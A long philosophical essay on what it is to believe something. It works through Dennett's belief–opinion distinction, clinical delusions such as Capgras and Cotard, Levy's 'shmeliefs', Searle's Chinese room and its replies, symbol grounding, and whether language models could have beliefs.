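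Dennett seems right about the slip, but the boy's belief is at least partly determinate. He evidently thought he was giving the right change, since he would have been embarrassed to learn he wasn't. We can say this much from the intentional stance. We don't also need to find a false belief that led him to the wrong amount, because people can make mistakes in arithmetic without having false beliefs about it.

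### Beliefs and opinions

Someone who affirms a creed she cannot explain will say the same thing next week, so she has not made a slip. Dennett described this state of mind in "How to Change Your Mind" (1978). Developing an idea of the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, he distinguished beliefs, which explain what a creature does, from opinions. To have an opinion is to accept a sentence as true, much like betting on it. Beliefs come in degrees and do not need words, so a dog can have them, but only language users have opinions. Our beliefs and desires predict our behaviour directly, while our opinions predict it only to the extent that they agree with our beliefs. For example, a man may study the accident figures, sincerely say that flying is safe and still grip the armrest throughout the flight.

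On this account, a woman who sincerely affirms the creed has an opinion, but what she believes depends on what else she does. She may pray when she is alone, forgive people who have wronged her and worry about divine judgement, while the man beside her in church says the same words and doesn't think about them again until the next Sunday. They have the same opinion but different beliefs. Neither necessarily believes that the three are one.

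Dennett's account is similar to Sperber's, but Sperber's reflective believer holds a claim to be true because of its source, whereas opinions in Dennett's sense are attached to sentences. Like the view that creeds are beliefs about sentences, Dennett's account easily describes the pupil who reveres "Blahbedy red" but is hard to apply to Christians who recite the same creed in different languages.

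The distinction between belief and opinion also protects the rationality constraint, which applies only to beliefs. A person can accept any number of contradictory sentences and still have sensible beliefs about everyday things like doors and milk. But if we call every irrational belief a mere opinion, nothing could count against the constraint. We need independent evidence that something is only an opinion, such as a conflict between what a person says and what she does. That evidence is hard to get for abstract subjects, where people do little except talk and reason. For example, it is not clear what behaviour would show whether Priest's view of the liar sentence is a belief or only an opinion.

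### A machine with every answer in a table

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could fit in an hour. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next line. It would seem to converse as well as a person, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

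Dennett would apparently have to count this machine as a believer. Stich describes Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act just like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes resemble Mary's, while Sally produces the same behavior by a quite different computation. Dennett held that someone who takes the intentional stance should attribute the same beliefs to all three.

A common reply is that Block's machine could not exist. If there were 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, there would be 1,000<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>60</sup>, possible conversations of 20 turns, and the Earth contains only about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms. Any real machine that conversed so well would therefore have to work out its answers from a much smaller store. Block accepted that nobody could build his machine, but argued that a correct account of intelligence must also be right about machines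 that are merely conceivable.

The reply is a good reason to take intelligent conversation as evidence that a machine is more than a lookup table. But anyone who uses conversation as evidence of what happens inside the machine admits that what happens there matters. An interpretationist could add a rule that excludes lookup tables, but she would then give up the view that successful attribution is all there is to having a belief. John Searle's Chinese room is meant to show that even a machine that computes its answers may understand nothing.

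### Are people rational enough?

Stich complained of Dennett's "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality" and wanted a version of the intentional stance without it. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people are not ideally rational. Smithies and colleagues describe an experiment by Peter Wason (1966) in which people see four cards marked A, B, 1 and 2. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 1 on the other." Only the A and the 2 can show that the rule is false. Most people turn over the A but not the 2, and many turn over the 1, although no letter on its back could break the rule.

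In another experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most people judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every bank teller who is a feminist is a bank teller.

These results would show that hardly anyone has beliefs if belief required perfect rationality, but an interpreter needs far less than that. Someone who turns over the wrong card has still understood the instructions and can tell an A from a 2, and people do much better at Wason's task when it involves catching cheats. Lewis required only "imperfect, near-enough rationality", as much as people assume when they predict what others will do. Smithies and colleagues point out that the experimental results surprised people, which suggests that people assume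 too much rationality. They think Lewis can answer that states still count as beliefs if they come close to fitting our everyday picture of belief, and they argue that delusions do not refute such a weak constraint.

Smithies and colleagues reject the rationality constraint for a different reason. They ask us to imagine a man who feels completely convinced of something whenever he considers it, though his conviction has no intelligible basis in evidence and no sensible effect on what he says, infers or does. In their view he still believes it, because a disposition to feel convinced that something is true is enough for believing it. Lewis allowed that such a madman could have beliefs if the same inner state plays the normal role in other members of his species. Smithies and colleagues reply that we can also imagine a species in which everyone is like him, or a madman who is the only member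 of his species. If these cases make sense, being minimally rational is not part of what it means to have beliefs.

It is hard to say what such a man would be convinced of. Smithies and colleagues answer that feeling convinced that there is milk in the fridge is different from feeling convinced that there isn't, and that the feeling may help determine its own content. But if illusions of thought are possible, a person can feel sure of something even though the feeling has no content. The madman never goes to the fridge because of his conviction and never concludes from it that he can have cereal. Smithies and colleagues would need to explain why he believes that there is milk, rather than merely seeming to himself to believe something.

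## Do people with delusions believe what they say?

Some psychiatric patients partly resemble the man Smithies and colleagues imagine, who feels convinced of things but never reasons from them or acts on them. These patients make an astonishing claim with complete conviction, stick to it whatever anyone shows them, and sometimes do very little about it. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual classifies delusions as "fixed beliefs", but some psychiatrists and philosophers doubt that they are beliefs at all.

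### "The real ones are gone"

A person with Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced someone close to her. Ansari, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Capgras Syndrome Triggered by Marital Separation*, describe a 46-year-old school administrator with no psychiatric history. She had just discovered that her husband was having an affair and wanted a divorce. Within days she was certain that identical impostors had replaced him and their 14-year-old daughter. "I can feel they're not my real family," she said. She locked her bedroom door at night, refused the meals they cooked and spent most of her time alone. Yet she spoke clearly, scored 28 out of 30 on a cognitive test and knew that other people found her claim unusual. Ansari and colleagues do not mention her looking for her real husband and daughter.

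Her doctors gave her an antipsychotic drug and psychotherapy. By the eighth week she no longer thought her daughter was an impostor, and she was cooking and helping with schoolwork again. She now said of her husband, "He feels different because I can't trust him anymore." After three months the delusion had gone.

Other patients act more forcefully on their delusions. *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression* (Zigic and Aljukic, 2025) describes a man of 84 who demanded to see his wife's identity card, threatened to report her to the police, and broke down the door when she locked herself in the bathroom. But according to Smithies and colleagues, many patients show no concern for the missing spouse and live contentedly with the supposed impostor.

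Patients with Capgras delusion often give reasons for calling someone an impostor, though poor ones. *Understanding Delusions* (Nie 2021) quotes some who pointed to "a little mark on the ear" or to eyes of a different colour. DS, a patient examined in *Capgras syndrome* (Hirstein and Ramachandran 1997), called his parents impostors when he was looking at them but not when he spoke to them on the telephone. This fits a common explanation of the delusion, that patients still recognise a familiar face but no longer have the feeling that normally goes with it.

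### A ghost with diabetes

Patients with Cotard delusion say that they are dead, or that parts of them no longer exist. The delusion is rare. *Cotard Syndrome in Neurological and Psychiatric Patients* reports three cases among 479 psychiatric patients and one among 842 neurological patients. The French psychiatrist Jules Cotard described the original case in an 1880 lecture, which Huarcaya-Victoria, Ledesma-Gastañadui and Huete-Cordova (2016) summarise in *Cotard's Syndrome in a Patient with Schizophrenia*. A 43-year-old woman said that she had no brain, nerves, stomach or soul, so she did not need to eat, and that she would exist for ever unless someone burned her.

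*“A ghost doesn’t need insulin,” Cotard’s delusion leading to diabetic ketoacidosis* (Robertson and Dunn, 2023) describes "Mr. B", a 19-year-old with diabetes who came to hospital dangerously ill and severely underweight because he had not been eating enough or using his insulin properly. He had tried to kill himself at 16, and he believed that he had succeeded and was now a ghost. His need for food and medicine did not feel real to him. He said that several days without eating could not harm him, since he was already dead. He also saw ghosts and overheard the dead talking. Yet he was calm and cooperative, his thinking was orderly, and he agreed to enter a psychiatric unit once his diabetes was under control.

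Even without the delusion that he was dead, he could have neglected himself for either of two reasons. He had obsessive-compulsive disorder, which he said gave him an aversion to needles, and he liked the way his body looked after he lost weight.

Other patients draw similar conclusions. *A Neuropsychiatric Analysis of the Cotard Delusion* (Sahoo and Josephs, 2018) lists a man of 44 who thought nobody could kill him because he was already dead. Smithies and colleagues cite a patient visiting South Africa who noticed the heat and, believing he was dead, concluded that he must be in hell. But patients also ignore conclusions that seem much more obvious. Some admit that their heart is beating and still say they are dead.

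### Empty words, beliefs or imaginings

The psychiatrist Germán Berrios argued in 1991 that delusions are empty speech acts. On his view, a patient who says "I am dead" seems to report a belief, but the sentence gives no information about the world or himself. If so, the patient may have something like an illusion of thought.

Berrios's view has trouble explaining the inferences patients draw. The conclusion that nobody can kill you follows from being dead but not from being tired, so the patient seems to be relying on what "dead" means. Berrios could reply that people also draw apparent consequences from nonsense, but this would explain only what patients say, not what they do. If Mr. B skipped meals because he thought a dead person could not starve, his sentence had enough content to affect what he ate. His other motives make this uncertain, though his remark about going without food suggests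 that the delusion played some part. Berrios's view is more plausible for patients who are generally confused. *Case Report: Cotard's syndrome associated with suicide attempt-related delirium* (Flach, Varga and colleagues, 2026) describes an 88-year-old man who often did not know where he was and said that he was dead and that people had cremated him. But he kept saying this in his more lucid intervals.

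The philosopher John Campbell raised a different difficulty in 2001. If you doubted that the woman in your kitchen was your wife, you could ask her about your honeymoon. A Capgras patient doesn't accept any such check. Campbell asked how the patient's words can keep their ordinary meaning if he no longer uses them in the ordinary ways. Campbell suggested that a delusion may work like what Wittgenstein called a framework proposition, such as that the Earth has existed for many years. People rarely test such a proposition, because they take it for granted when they test others. Someone with a different framework might then mean something different by the same words.

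Mr. B did not apply "dead" to himself as others would, since dead people cannot discuss their treatment with doctors. But he called himself a ghost, and ghosts in stories can talk and walk and do not need to eat. The man of 88 has no such story to explain how he can speak after his own cremation. However, he also said that his wife had died, and his meaning there is clear. If a patient applies "dead" correctly to everyone else, the simplest explanation is that he means what other people mean by it and is wrong about himself. Burge's patient likewise meant what other people mean by "arthritis" and was wrong about his own case. He accepted correction and a Cotard patient does not, but the Cotard patient is rejecting the doctor's opinion of his condition rather than her definition of death.

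Lisa Bortolotti argues that delusions are beliefs, and that they are irrational in the same way as superstition, racial prejudice and self-deception, only more so. She requires a belief to be connected with the person's other states, to be sensitive to evidence and to show in behaviour. Mr. B's state is connected with his other states and, allowing for his other motives, probably shows in his behaviour. Sensitivity to evidence is harder for it to meet. A prejudiced man can avoid the people who would prove him wrong, but Mr. B could not avoid the evidence of his own breathing. The administrator gave up her claim gradually during treatment, which suggests that a delusion can at least weaken, but we cannot tell whether she was responding to evidence or to the drug.

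Bortolotti concluded that belief is not subject to a rationality constraint. Smithies and colleagues reply that her own conditions for belief are a weak rationality constraint. They argue that a belief shows in behaviour only if it leads to actions that make some sense in light of it, so merely making someone sneeze would not count. They add that if ordinary prejudice is rational enough to count as belief, and delusions differ from it only in degree, delusions may be rational enough too.

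Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft accept the constraint and conclude that delusions are imaginings that patients mistake for beliefs. This explains why a patient can draw some consequences of being dead and ignore others, as readers do with a novel. It also explains why many Capgras patients do nothing about the missing spouse. Mr. B's case fits less well, because a child who plays a ghost all afternoon still eats her supper. Currie and Ravenscroft could answer that the child knows she is pretending, while Mr. B didn't know he was imagining. But the more an imagining guides what a person does about food and medicine, the less it differs from a belief.

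### How much irrationality is too much?

Smithies and colleagues use Capgras delusion as the start of an argument that the concept of belief sets no limit on irrationality.

1. All Capgras patients believe their claim, including those who live contentedly with the impostor. What they share is a disposition to feel convinced of it when they consider it.
2. Now imagine a man with "super-Capgras" delusion, whose conviction that his wife is an impostor is cut off from evidence, reasoning, speech and action. He has the same disposition, so he too believes the claim.
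3. Nothing changes if all his convictions become like this one, or if everyone else in his species is the same. So a whole species could have beliefs without being even minimally rational.

They think it would be arbitrary to draw a line along the way that included every real patient and excluded the imaginary ones.

Schwitzgebel rejects the first step because he thinks some Capgras patients are in between believing and not believing. He says the same of Juliet, an imaginary professor who sincerely maintains that all races are equally intelligent but whose unguarded reactions and judgements are systematically racist. Smithies and colleagues reply that unless Juliet believes what she says, we cannot explain why she keeps saying it. But it seems Schwitzgebel can explain this by citing her dispositions to say it and to feel sure of it, without deciding whether they add up to a belief.

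They also explain why Lewis accepted the constraint. On his view, a gluon is whatever plays the role that particle physics assigns to gluons. He thought that "belief" likewise gets its meaning from the everyday theory people use to predict each other's behavior, which assumes that people are at least a little rational. Smithies and colleagues answer that we also know belief from the inside. A person can know what pain feels like without knowing what it causes, and they think the same is true of feeling convinced.

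If your wife suddenly seems like a stranger, an illness affecting your feelings is a far better explanation than an impostor. Some people with damage to the frontal lobes lose the normal response to familiar faces and never suspect an impostor. Both points count against an argument that a defender of the constraint might make, that patients reason well from strange experiences.

The defender would do better to accept the first two steps and reject the third. The philosopher Tony Stone and the psychologist Andy Young wrote that Capgras patients have "an island of irrationality within a sea of rationality". The same is true of the man with super-Capgras delusion, who recognises his house, knows what a wife is and could spot a forged banknote. These other beliefs give him the concepts of a wife and an impostor, so it is clear what he is convinced of. The third step removes those beliefs. A man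 whose every conviction is mad may still have a feeling of certainty, but nothing in how he sorts, infers or acts connects that feeling with wives rather than with any other subject. The defender therefore has a reason to stop at the second step and does not need a sharp boundary, just as we can tell children from adults without naming the day on which a child becomes an adult.

Smithies and colleagues would reply with their suggestion that a feeling of conviction helps to determine its own content. If the feeling could determine its content alone, the third step would stand. The comparison with pain does not show that it could, because a pain, unlike a conviction, does not have to represent that something is the case.

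### Fans of a flat Earth

Most people who profess bizarre things are not ill. Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, asks whether those who say that the Earth is flat, or that leading Democrats abuse children in Satanic rituals, believe it. He holds that a genuine belief changes in response to evidence, and affects behaviour when it is relevant and the person has it in mind. A "shmelief" resembles a belief but began as play. The person imagined that the world was like that, became absorbed and no longer realises that she is imagining it. She sincerely reports it as a belief, but is mistaken about her own state of mind.

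The psychologist Sebastian Dieguez, who has developed this idea most fully, thinks shmeliefs are very common. Levy thinks two simpler explanations account for many apparent cases.

People may not mean what they say. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Fifteen per cent of those who said they had voted for Trump chose Trump's crowd, although it was plainly smaller. Levy thinks they were expressing support for their side. Other people answer surveys as a joke, or make up an opinion on the spot and then forget it.

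The other explanation is that the content is vague or difficult. Levy compares such a belief to a pirate's treasure map whose only direction is "30 paces from the big palm tree", which is a poor map but still a map. Someone who believes in the Trinity may do little about it because she cannot tell what it implies and leaves that to priests, much as she leaves the details of evolution to biologists. Levy therefore agrees with Sperber that she is a believer, but does not suppose that she has a special way of believing.

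That leaves people who sincerely make a stable claim but ignore its obvious consequences. Anyone who believed that politicians were holding children captive would want to free the children, yet most people who say this only post about it. Levy thinks that some of them started by playing a game in which their side were the heroes. Friends join in, and denials by the authorities look like part of the plot. When a player stops to ask whether she believes that vaccines are meant to kill people, she thinks of a less dramatic claim that she does believe, such as that drug companies have manipulated trials. This reassures her, and she goes back to the first claim.

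This makes the theory harder to test. Levy says that shmelievers are slow to act, but his examples include people who invaded the US Capitol because they believed, or shmelieved, that the election was stolen. He can say that the duller belief at the core motivated them, or that they had forgotten they were playing. But if a shmelief can lead someone to do that, inaction is no longer a reliable sign of one.

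### Telling the two apart

Levy's account still suggests some things an observer could try.

| What the observer does | A believer would probably | A shmeliever would probably |
|---|---|---|
| Points out an obvious and costly step that the claim calls for | take it, or give a reason not to | agree and put it off |
| Proposes a fair test and settles in advance what each result would mean | become less sure if the result went against her | avoid the test or treat the result as another clue |
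| Takes the claim entirely seriously and starts making practical plans | welcome the help | become uneasy or change the subject |

The last test comes from research on children, who happily serve play-dough biscuits at a pretend tea but are surprised if the experimenter bites into one. Before using any of these tests, the observer should check that the person knows what her claim implies. Otherwise, her failure to act on it may show only that she half understands it.

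Levy tentatively extends his account to delusions. The administrator's case has the right structure, since she had a duller belief, that she could no longer trust her husband, and kept it when the delusion went. But she did not arrive at the delusion through play, and nothing suggests that she enjoyed it. Testing how she responded to evidence would help little, because delusions resist evidence whether or not they are beliefs. Her actions are a better guide to whether she believed it. She began to refuse her daughter's cooking when she took her for an impostor, and was looking after her again once she no longer did. We would expect this if she believed the delusion, though her fear also faded over those weeks, which could explain the change instead.

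An observer would need to separate Mr. B's delusion from his other motives. If he still refused insulin that he could take without a needle, his fear of needles would not explain the refusal. If he refused even food that he knew would not change his weight, his wish to be thin would not explain that either. And if he ate whenever he briefly forgot that he was dead, and stopped when he remembered, it would be hard to deny that he believed he was dead.

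## What does the Chinese room show about understanding and belief?

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, described a case in which a man behind a locked door exchanges notes that make perfect sense, although he understands none of them. An observer who doubts what Mr. B says can watch what he eats, but someone exchanging notes with the man behind the door has only the notes to go on.

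Searle argued against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, they answer no, even though the story doesn't say. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a store of information about what usually happens in restaurants.

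### Three batches of Chinese writing

Searle imagines being locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and is not even sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which he uses to choose what symbols to hand back. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone.

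The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the English rules the program and refer to the symbols he hands back as answers. He knows none of this. Eventually he becomes so quick, and the rules so good, that nobody can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. They also ask him about stories in English, and his answers in both languages look equally good to them. But he answers the English questions by understanding the words, and the Chinese ones by matching shapes.

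Searle later stated the argument in premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives his 1984 version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents (semantics).
3. Syntax is not by itself enough for content.
4. So no program is by itself enough for a mind.

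Searle supports the second premise by noting that we identify the belief that it is raining by its content, which includes what would make it true. That content stays the same whichever language someone uses to express the belief. The Chinese room supports the third premise, because the man has all the syntax and still doesn't know what the symbols mean.

Critics reply that a running computer is more than syntax, because its physical states cause one another. David Chalmers parodied the argument by arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle can answer that a cake crumbles because of its flour and butter, whereas almost any material can run a program. His example is a computer built from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. So the dispute is about whether the organisation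 shared by all machines running the same program could be enough for a mind.

### The man, the room and the program

Three conclusions are easy to run together here:

- The man does not understand Chinese.
- Nothing in the room understands Chinese, including the whole system of man, rules and paper.
- No program could be enough for understanding Chinese.

Harnad (2005), in *Searle's Chinese Room Argument*, infers directly from the man's failure to understand Chinese that the computer doesn't understand it either. Searle justifies this step by saying that the computer has nothing the man lacks. But if the program made something other than the man understand Chinese, it would still have produced understanding. So to show that no program is enough, Searle has to show that nothing in the room understands Chinese. If he can do that, he can easily extend the conclusion to other programs, because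 the man could follow any program.

It seems clear that the man does not understand Chinese. Larry Hauser has suggested that he might understand it without being aware of it, but any such understanding would affect only which symbols he hands back. If someone handed him a note in Chinese saying that the building was on fire, he might follow his rules and produce a suitably alarmed reply, but he would not know to leave.

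Searle's conclusion about programs would not rule out thinking machines. He says that brains are machines, and that people could in principle build another machine with the same causal powers. He claims only that running a program would not be what made that machine think.

### The systems reply

The reply Searle heard at Berkeley was that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. That system consists of the man, the rule book, the stored symbols and the paper he calculates on. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either, since it is just a part of him.

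Jack Copeland points out that this doesn't follow, because a part of a person can do something that the person cannot. On one view of how people catch cricket balls, something in their brains solves equations that they could not solve themselves.

David Cole argues that if running the program creates understanding, that understanding belongs to a "virtual mind", distinct from both the man and the system that produces it. If someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply will not describe the man. With another set of rules, he could also answer questions in Korean, and those answers might describe a different life and deny any knowledge of Chinese. On this view, the man's ignorance of Chinese would be as irrelevant as a single neuron's ignorance of English.

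Searle responds that the part of him that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. But whether the Chinese part knows more than that is the point in dispute. He accuses his opponents of a similar fault, saying they simply insist that the system must understand. He adds that, by their standard, his stomach would understand too, since we can describe it as processing information. This comparison is weak, because we would predict the room's replies far better by treating it as someone who knows the story, and we gain nothing by treating a stomach that way. However, interpretationism would have to be true for better prediction to prove that the system understands. Searle has shown that good answers alone don't settle whether the system understands, but he has not shown that it understands nothing.

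Searle relies heavily on how absurd it seems that a man and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese. Paul and Patricia Churchland replied with the story of a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. Waving the magnet does produce such waves, but if he waves it three times a second, they oscillate far too slowly to be visible, since visible light oscillates roughly 500 trillion times a second. The Churchlands agreed that Searle's room understands nothing, but they denied that he could learn this from how it seems. Their example is a good warning about intuition, but it gives no reason to think that a faster room would understand, because physicists have a well-tested theory that connects light with magnetism and nobody has a comparable theory of understanding.

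### A robot and some water pipes

People at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle replies that this already gives up strong AI, because it adds causal links with the world to the program. He also thinks the links wouldn't produce understanding. He imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of the symbols he hands back move the legs. He doesn't know this, and he understands no more than he did in the room.

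Jerry Fodor accepted that a program is not enough but thought the robot might still have beliefs. He argued that Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, not that every link would fail. The man's ignorance doesn't settle the question for the robot any more than it did for the room. Asked in Chinese what it sees, the robot might name an old friend, while the man, asked in English, would describe four walls. So Searle refutes strong AI as he defined it, but he doesn't show that a suitably connected machine could have no beliefs. Anyone who agrees with Burge that a patient's beliefs about arthritis depend partly on other people should expect connections outside the head to matter.

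In another reply, the program simulates every firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The answers come out in Chinese, but Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. Just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, he argues, the simulation copies the pattern of firing without the causal powers through which a brain produces mental states.

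This argument depends on the intuition that water pipes can't think, and no longer on the man's ignorance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But a collection of cells squirting chemicals at one another doesn't look as if it could think either. The comparison with rain is also inconclusive, because a computer that simulates an adding machine gives you the right total. Searle would say the total is a sum only to the people who read it.

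Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle's view by imagining that surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal as the neurons did. If Searle is right, you would probably go on talking exactly as you do now, but at some stage you would stop meaning anything by it. Searle leaves it to science to discover which causal powers matter for meaning and whether anything besides a brain has them. Until scientists find out, he cannot say when you would stop meaning anything, and nothing you said or did would reveal it.

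### Other minds

Other people at Yale asked how Searle knew that anyone understands Chinese. We judge people by their behaviour, so it seems unfair to deny that a machine understands when it behaves the same way. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to others when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. This distinction is fair, because behaviour can be evidence of understanding without being the understanding itself, just as a high temperature is evidence of an infection but not the infection.

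Searle also admitted that if a robot behaved like a person, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with mental states if we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would change our minds on learning that a program fully explained its behaviour. We credit dogs with mental states partly because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. On this view, behaviour is good evidence of mental states, but facts about what is inside can outweigh it. But discovering a program should outweigh it only if we already have reason to think that programs don't produce understanding. Steven Pinker mentions a science-fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans think because they have discovered that our heads are full of meat.

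### Quarters in Panama

Some critics objected that the symbols in the room do mean something, since they are Chinese. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle answered that their intentionality, or aboutness, is only derived. He came to distinguish three cases. Sydney's belief that there is beer in the fridge has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about beer whether or not anyone interprets it. The word "beer" on her shopping list has derived intentionality, because it is about beer only through the way people use it. When we say that water wants to run downhill, the intentionality is merely "as-if", because we are only speaking as if water had a desire. Searle puts the thermostat's supposed beliefs in the as-if group and says that a computer's symbols have only the meanings people give them.

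In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) replied that human intentionality is derived too. He began with an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Sometimes a metal slug also puts it into Q, and we call that a mistake. US mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as American quarters, and such machines accept either coin. If a drinks business in Panama chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, Q now indicates a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug. Q's meaning depends on what people use the machine for, since it has changed while nothing inside the machine has.

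Searle could accept all of that, so Dennett added another example. Suppose you build a robot to keep your sleeping body safe until the year 2401. You can't direct it while you sleep, so it has to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and perhaps form alliances with other robots. Searle would say that the robot has only derived intentionality, because you built it to serve your purposes. But on Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, we are survival machines for our genes. If being designed to serve something else makes the robot's intentionality derived, ours is derived too.

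Dennett raised the difficulty that genes and natural selection have no purposes of their own. He answered that natural selection can favour a feature for a reason without representing the reason. Hearts, for instance, spread because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm. He accepted that our thoughts would then be in the same position as Q, so that there might sometimes be no fact about exactly what we mean, and we would have no special authority about it.

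It seems to me better to say that "derived" is being asked to do two jobs.

Sydney's shopping list depends for its meaning on people reading it as English, while her belief about the beer doesn't depend on anyone's reading, even if evolution explains how she came to be able to have beliefs. So Searle can accept the evolutionary story and still call her belief intrinsic. But the robot's states also guide it for centuries while its builder is asleep and nobody interprets them. If having been designed doesn't count against Sydney, it shouldn't count against the robot. Searle then needs some other difference between them, and the only one he offers is the unknown causal powers of the brain.

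Fred Dretske suggested to Dennett that an artefact could not have original intentionality when first switched on, but might acquire it by learning from its own experience. Dennett replied that natural selection is also a process of trial and error, so if learning can give a state its meaning, evolution should be able to do so too.

### A dictionary with no pictures

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself and not depend on meanings in our heads. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Each string of symbols you look up is defined only by more symbols, so you never reach anything you understand.

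*The Symbol Grounding Problem* also sketches a solution that starts from the senses. It describes a system with "iconic" representations, which resemble what reaches its sensors, and "categorical" ones, which pick out the features that members of a category share. The system's elementary symbols are names for these categories, and it can combine them to define other categories. A system that can recognise horses and stripes could learn that a zebra is a striped horse, and might then recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

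This explains why the student who can define "retropositional" only by "resublimation" seems to have learned so little. It also shows that a word can have a grounded meaning without a direct link to the senses, as long as its definition eventually leads to words that have one. Philosophers now ask whether the words language models produce refer to anything in a similar way.

However, Dennett's drinks machine also has a detector that picks out a category, but it doesn't settle whether Q means a quarter or a quarter-balboa. So a link to the senses narrows down what a symbol could mean but doesn't always fix it. Harnad himself later argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

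### What the man believes

Suppose the man hands out the Chinese sentence for "The customer did not eat the hamburger." He doesn't believe that the customer left it uneaten, because he has no idea that the story is about a customer. When a friend vouched for the German sentence, Tom didn't believe that there was milk in the fridge, but he did believe that the sentence was true. The man is further from belief than Tom was, because he doesn't know that he is handling sentences. If someone told him that his answers were true statements in Chinese, he would, like Tom, believe that they were true without knowing what they meant.

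So a series of answers can be perfectly coherent by outside standards even though the person who produces them believes none of them. This doesn't refute interpretationism, because an interpreter who watched everything the man did, including his failure to leave when the note said the building was on fire, would not credit him with beliefs about what the Chinese notes say. The people outside misjudge him because they see too little of what he does.

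An interpretationist might credit the whole system with the belief about the hamburger, but she has little evidence for it if the system only answers questions. The robot can give her more evidence by acting. If it reads the note about the fire, leaves the building and warns the people it meets, she will say that it believes there is a fire. A representationalist will first ask whether something inside it has that content and plays the right role, and a dispositionalist who counts feelings among the relevant dispositions will ask whether it is afraid. Searle will say that it believes nothing if a program explains everything it does, but he would first have to show that no program could be enough, and the man's ignorance doesn't show that.

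The people outside also cannot settle the matter by asking. If they write "Do you understand Chinese?" in Chinese, the answer will be yes, because a native speaker would say yes. The man will hand over the answer without knowing he was asked a question.

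## On what grounds could a language model be said to believe?

Much like the program Searle imagined, a language model answers questions, in Chinese or English, by calculating with symbols. Given "New Orleans is in", it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers of calculation, which add information to each token's list from the tokens before it. It then gives every possible next token a probability, high for "Louisiana" and tiny for "banana". A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Engineers train the model on vast amounts of text, repeatedly adjusting its settings so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To make a chatbot such as ChatGPT, they then train it further on people's ratings of its answers.

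The first stage of training rewards good guesses about text, whether or not the text is true. Some critics conclude that a model cannot know or believe anything, because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer that this confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Natural selection favoured people for leaving descendants rather than for believing truths, yet people believe many truths. Likewise, a model might keep track of what is true because doing so helps it predict text. This argument shows only that a model could have beliefs.

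### The octopus and the catapult

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot connect its words with the world. They imagined two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph, and a hyper-intelligent octopus that listens in on the cable. The octopus has never seen a tree, but it learns how the two people use the word "tree" and can imitate them quite well. Then one person invents a catapult and tells the other about it. Because the octopus knows only the patterns in earlier messages, it seems unable to understand what a catapult is or predict how one works.

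In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) are unsure what the octopus could represent, but they point out that a clever enough reader could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network of the same type as a language model only on the outputs of a process with hidden states. The network came to represent how likely each hidden state was. This shows that learning to predict symbols can lead a network to represent something about the process that produces them. It doesn't show that the octopus could work out what a catapult is, because an island is much more complex than the artificial process in the experiment. The objection also applies only to models trained purely on text, and many models now take in images.

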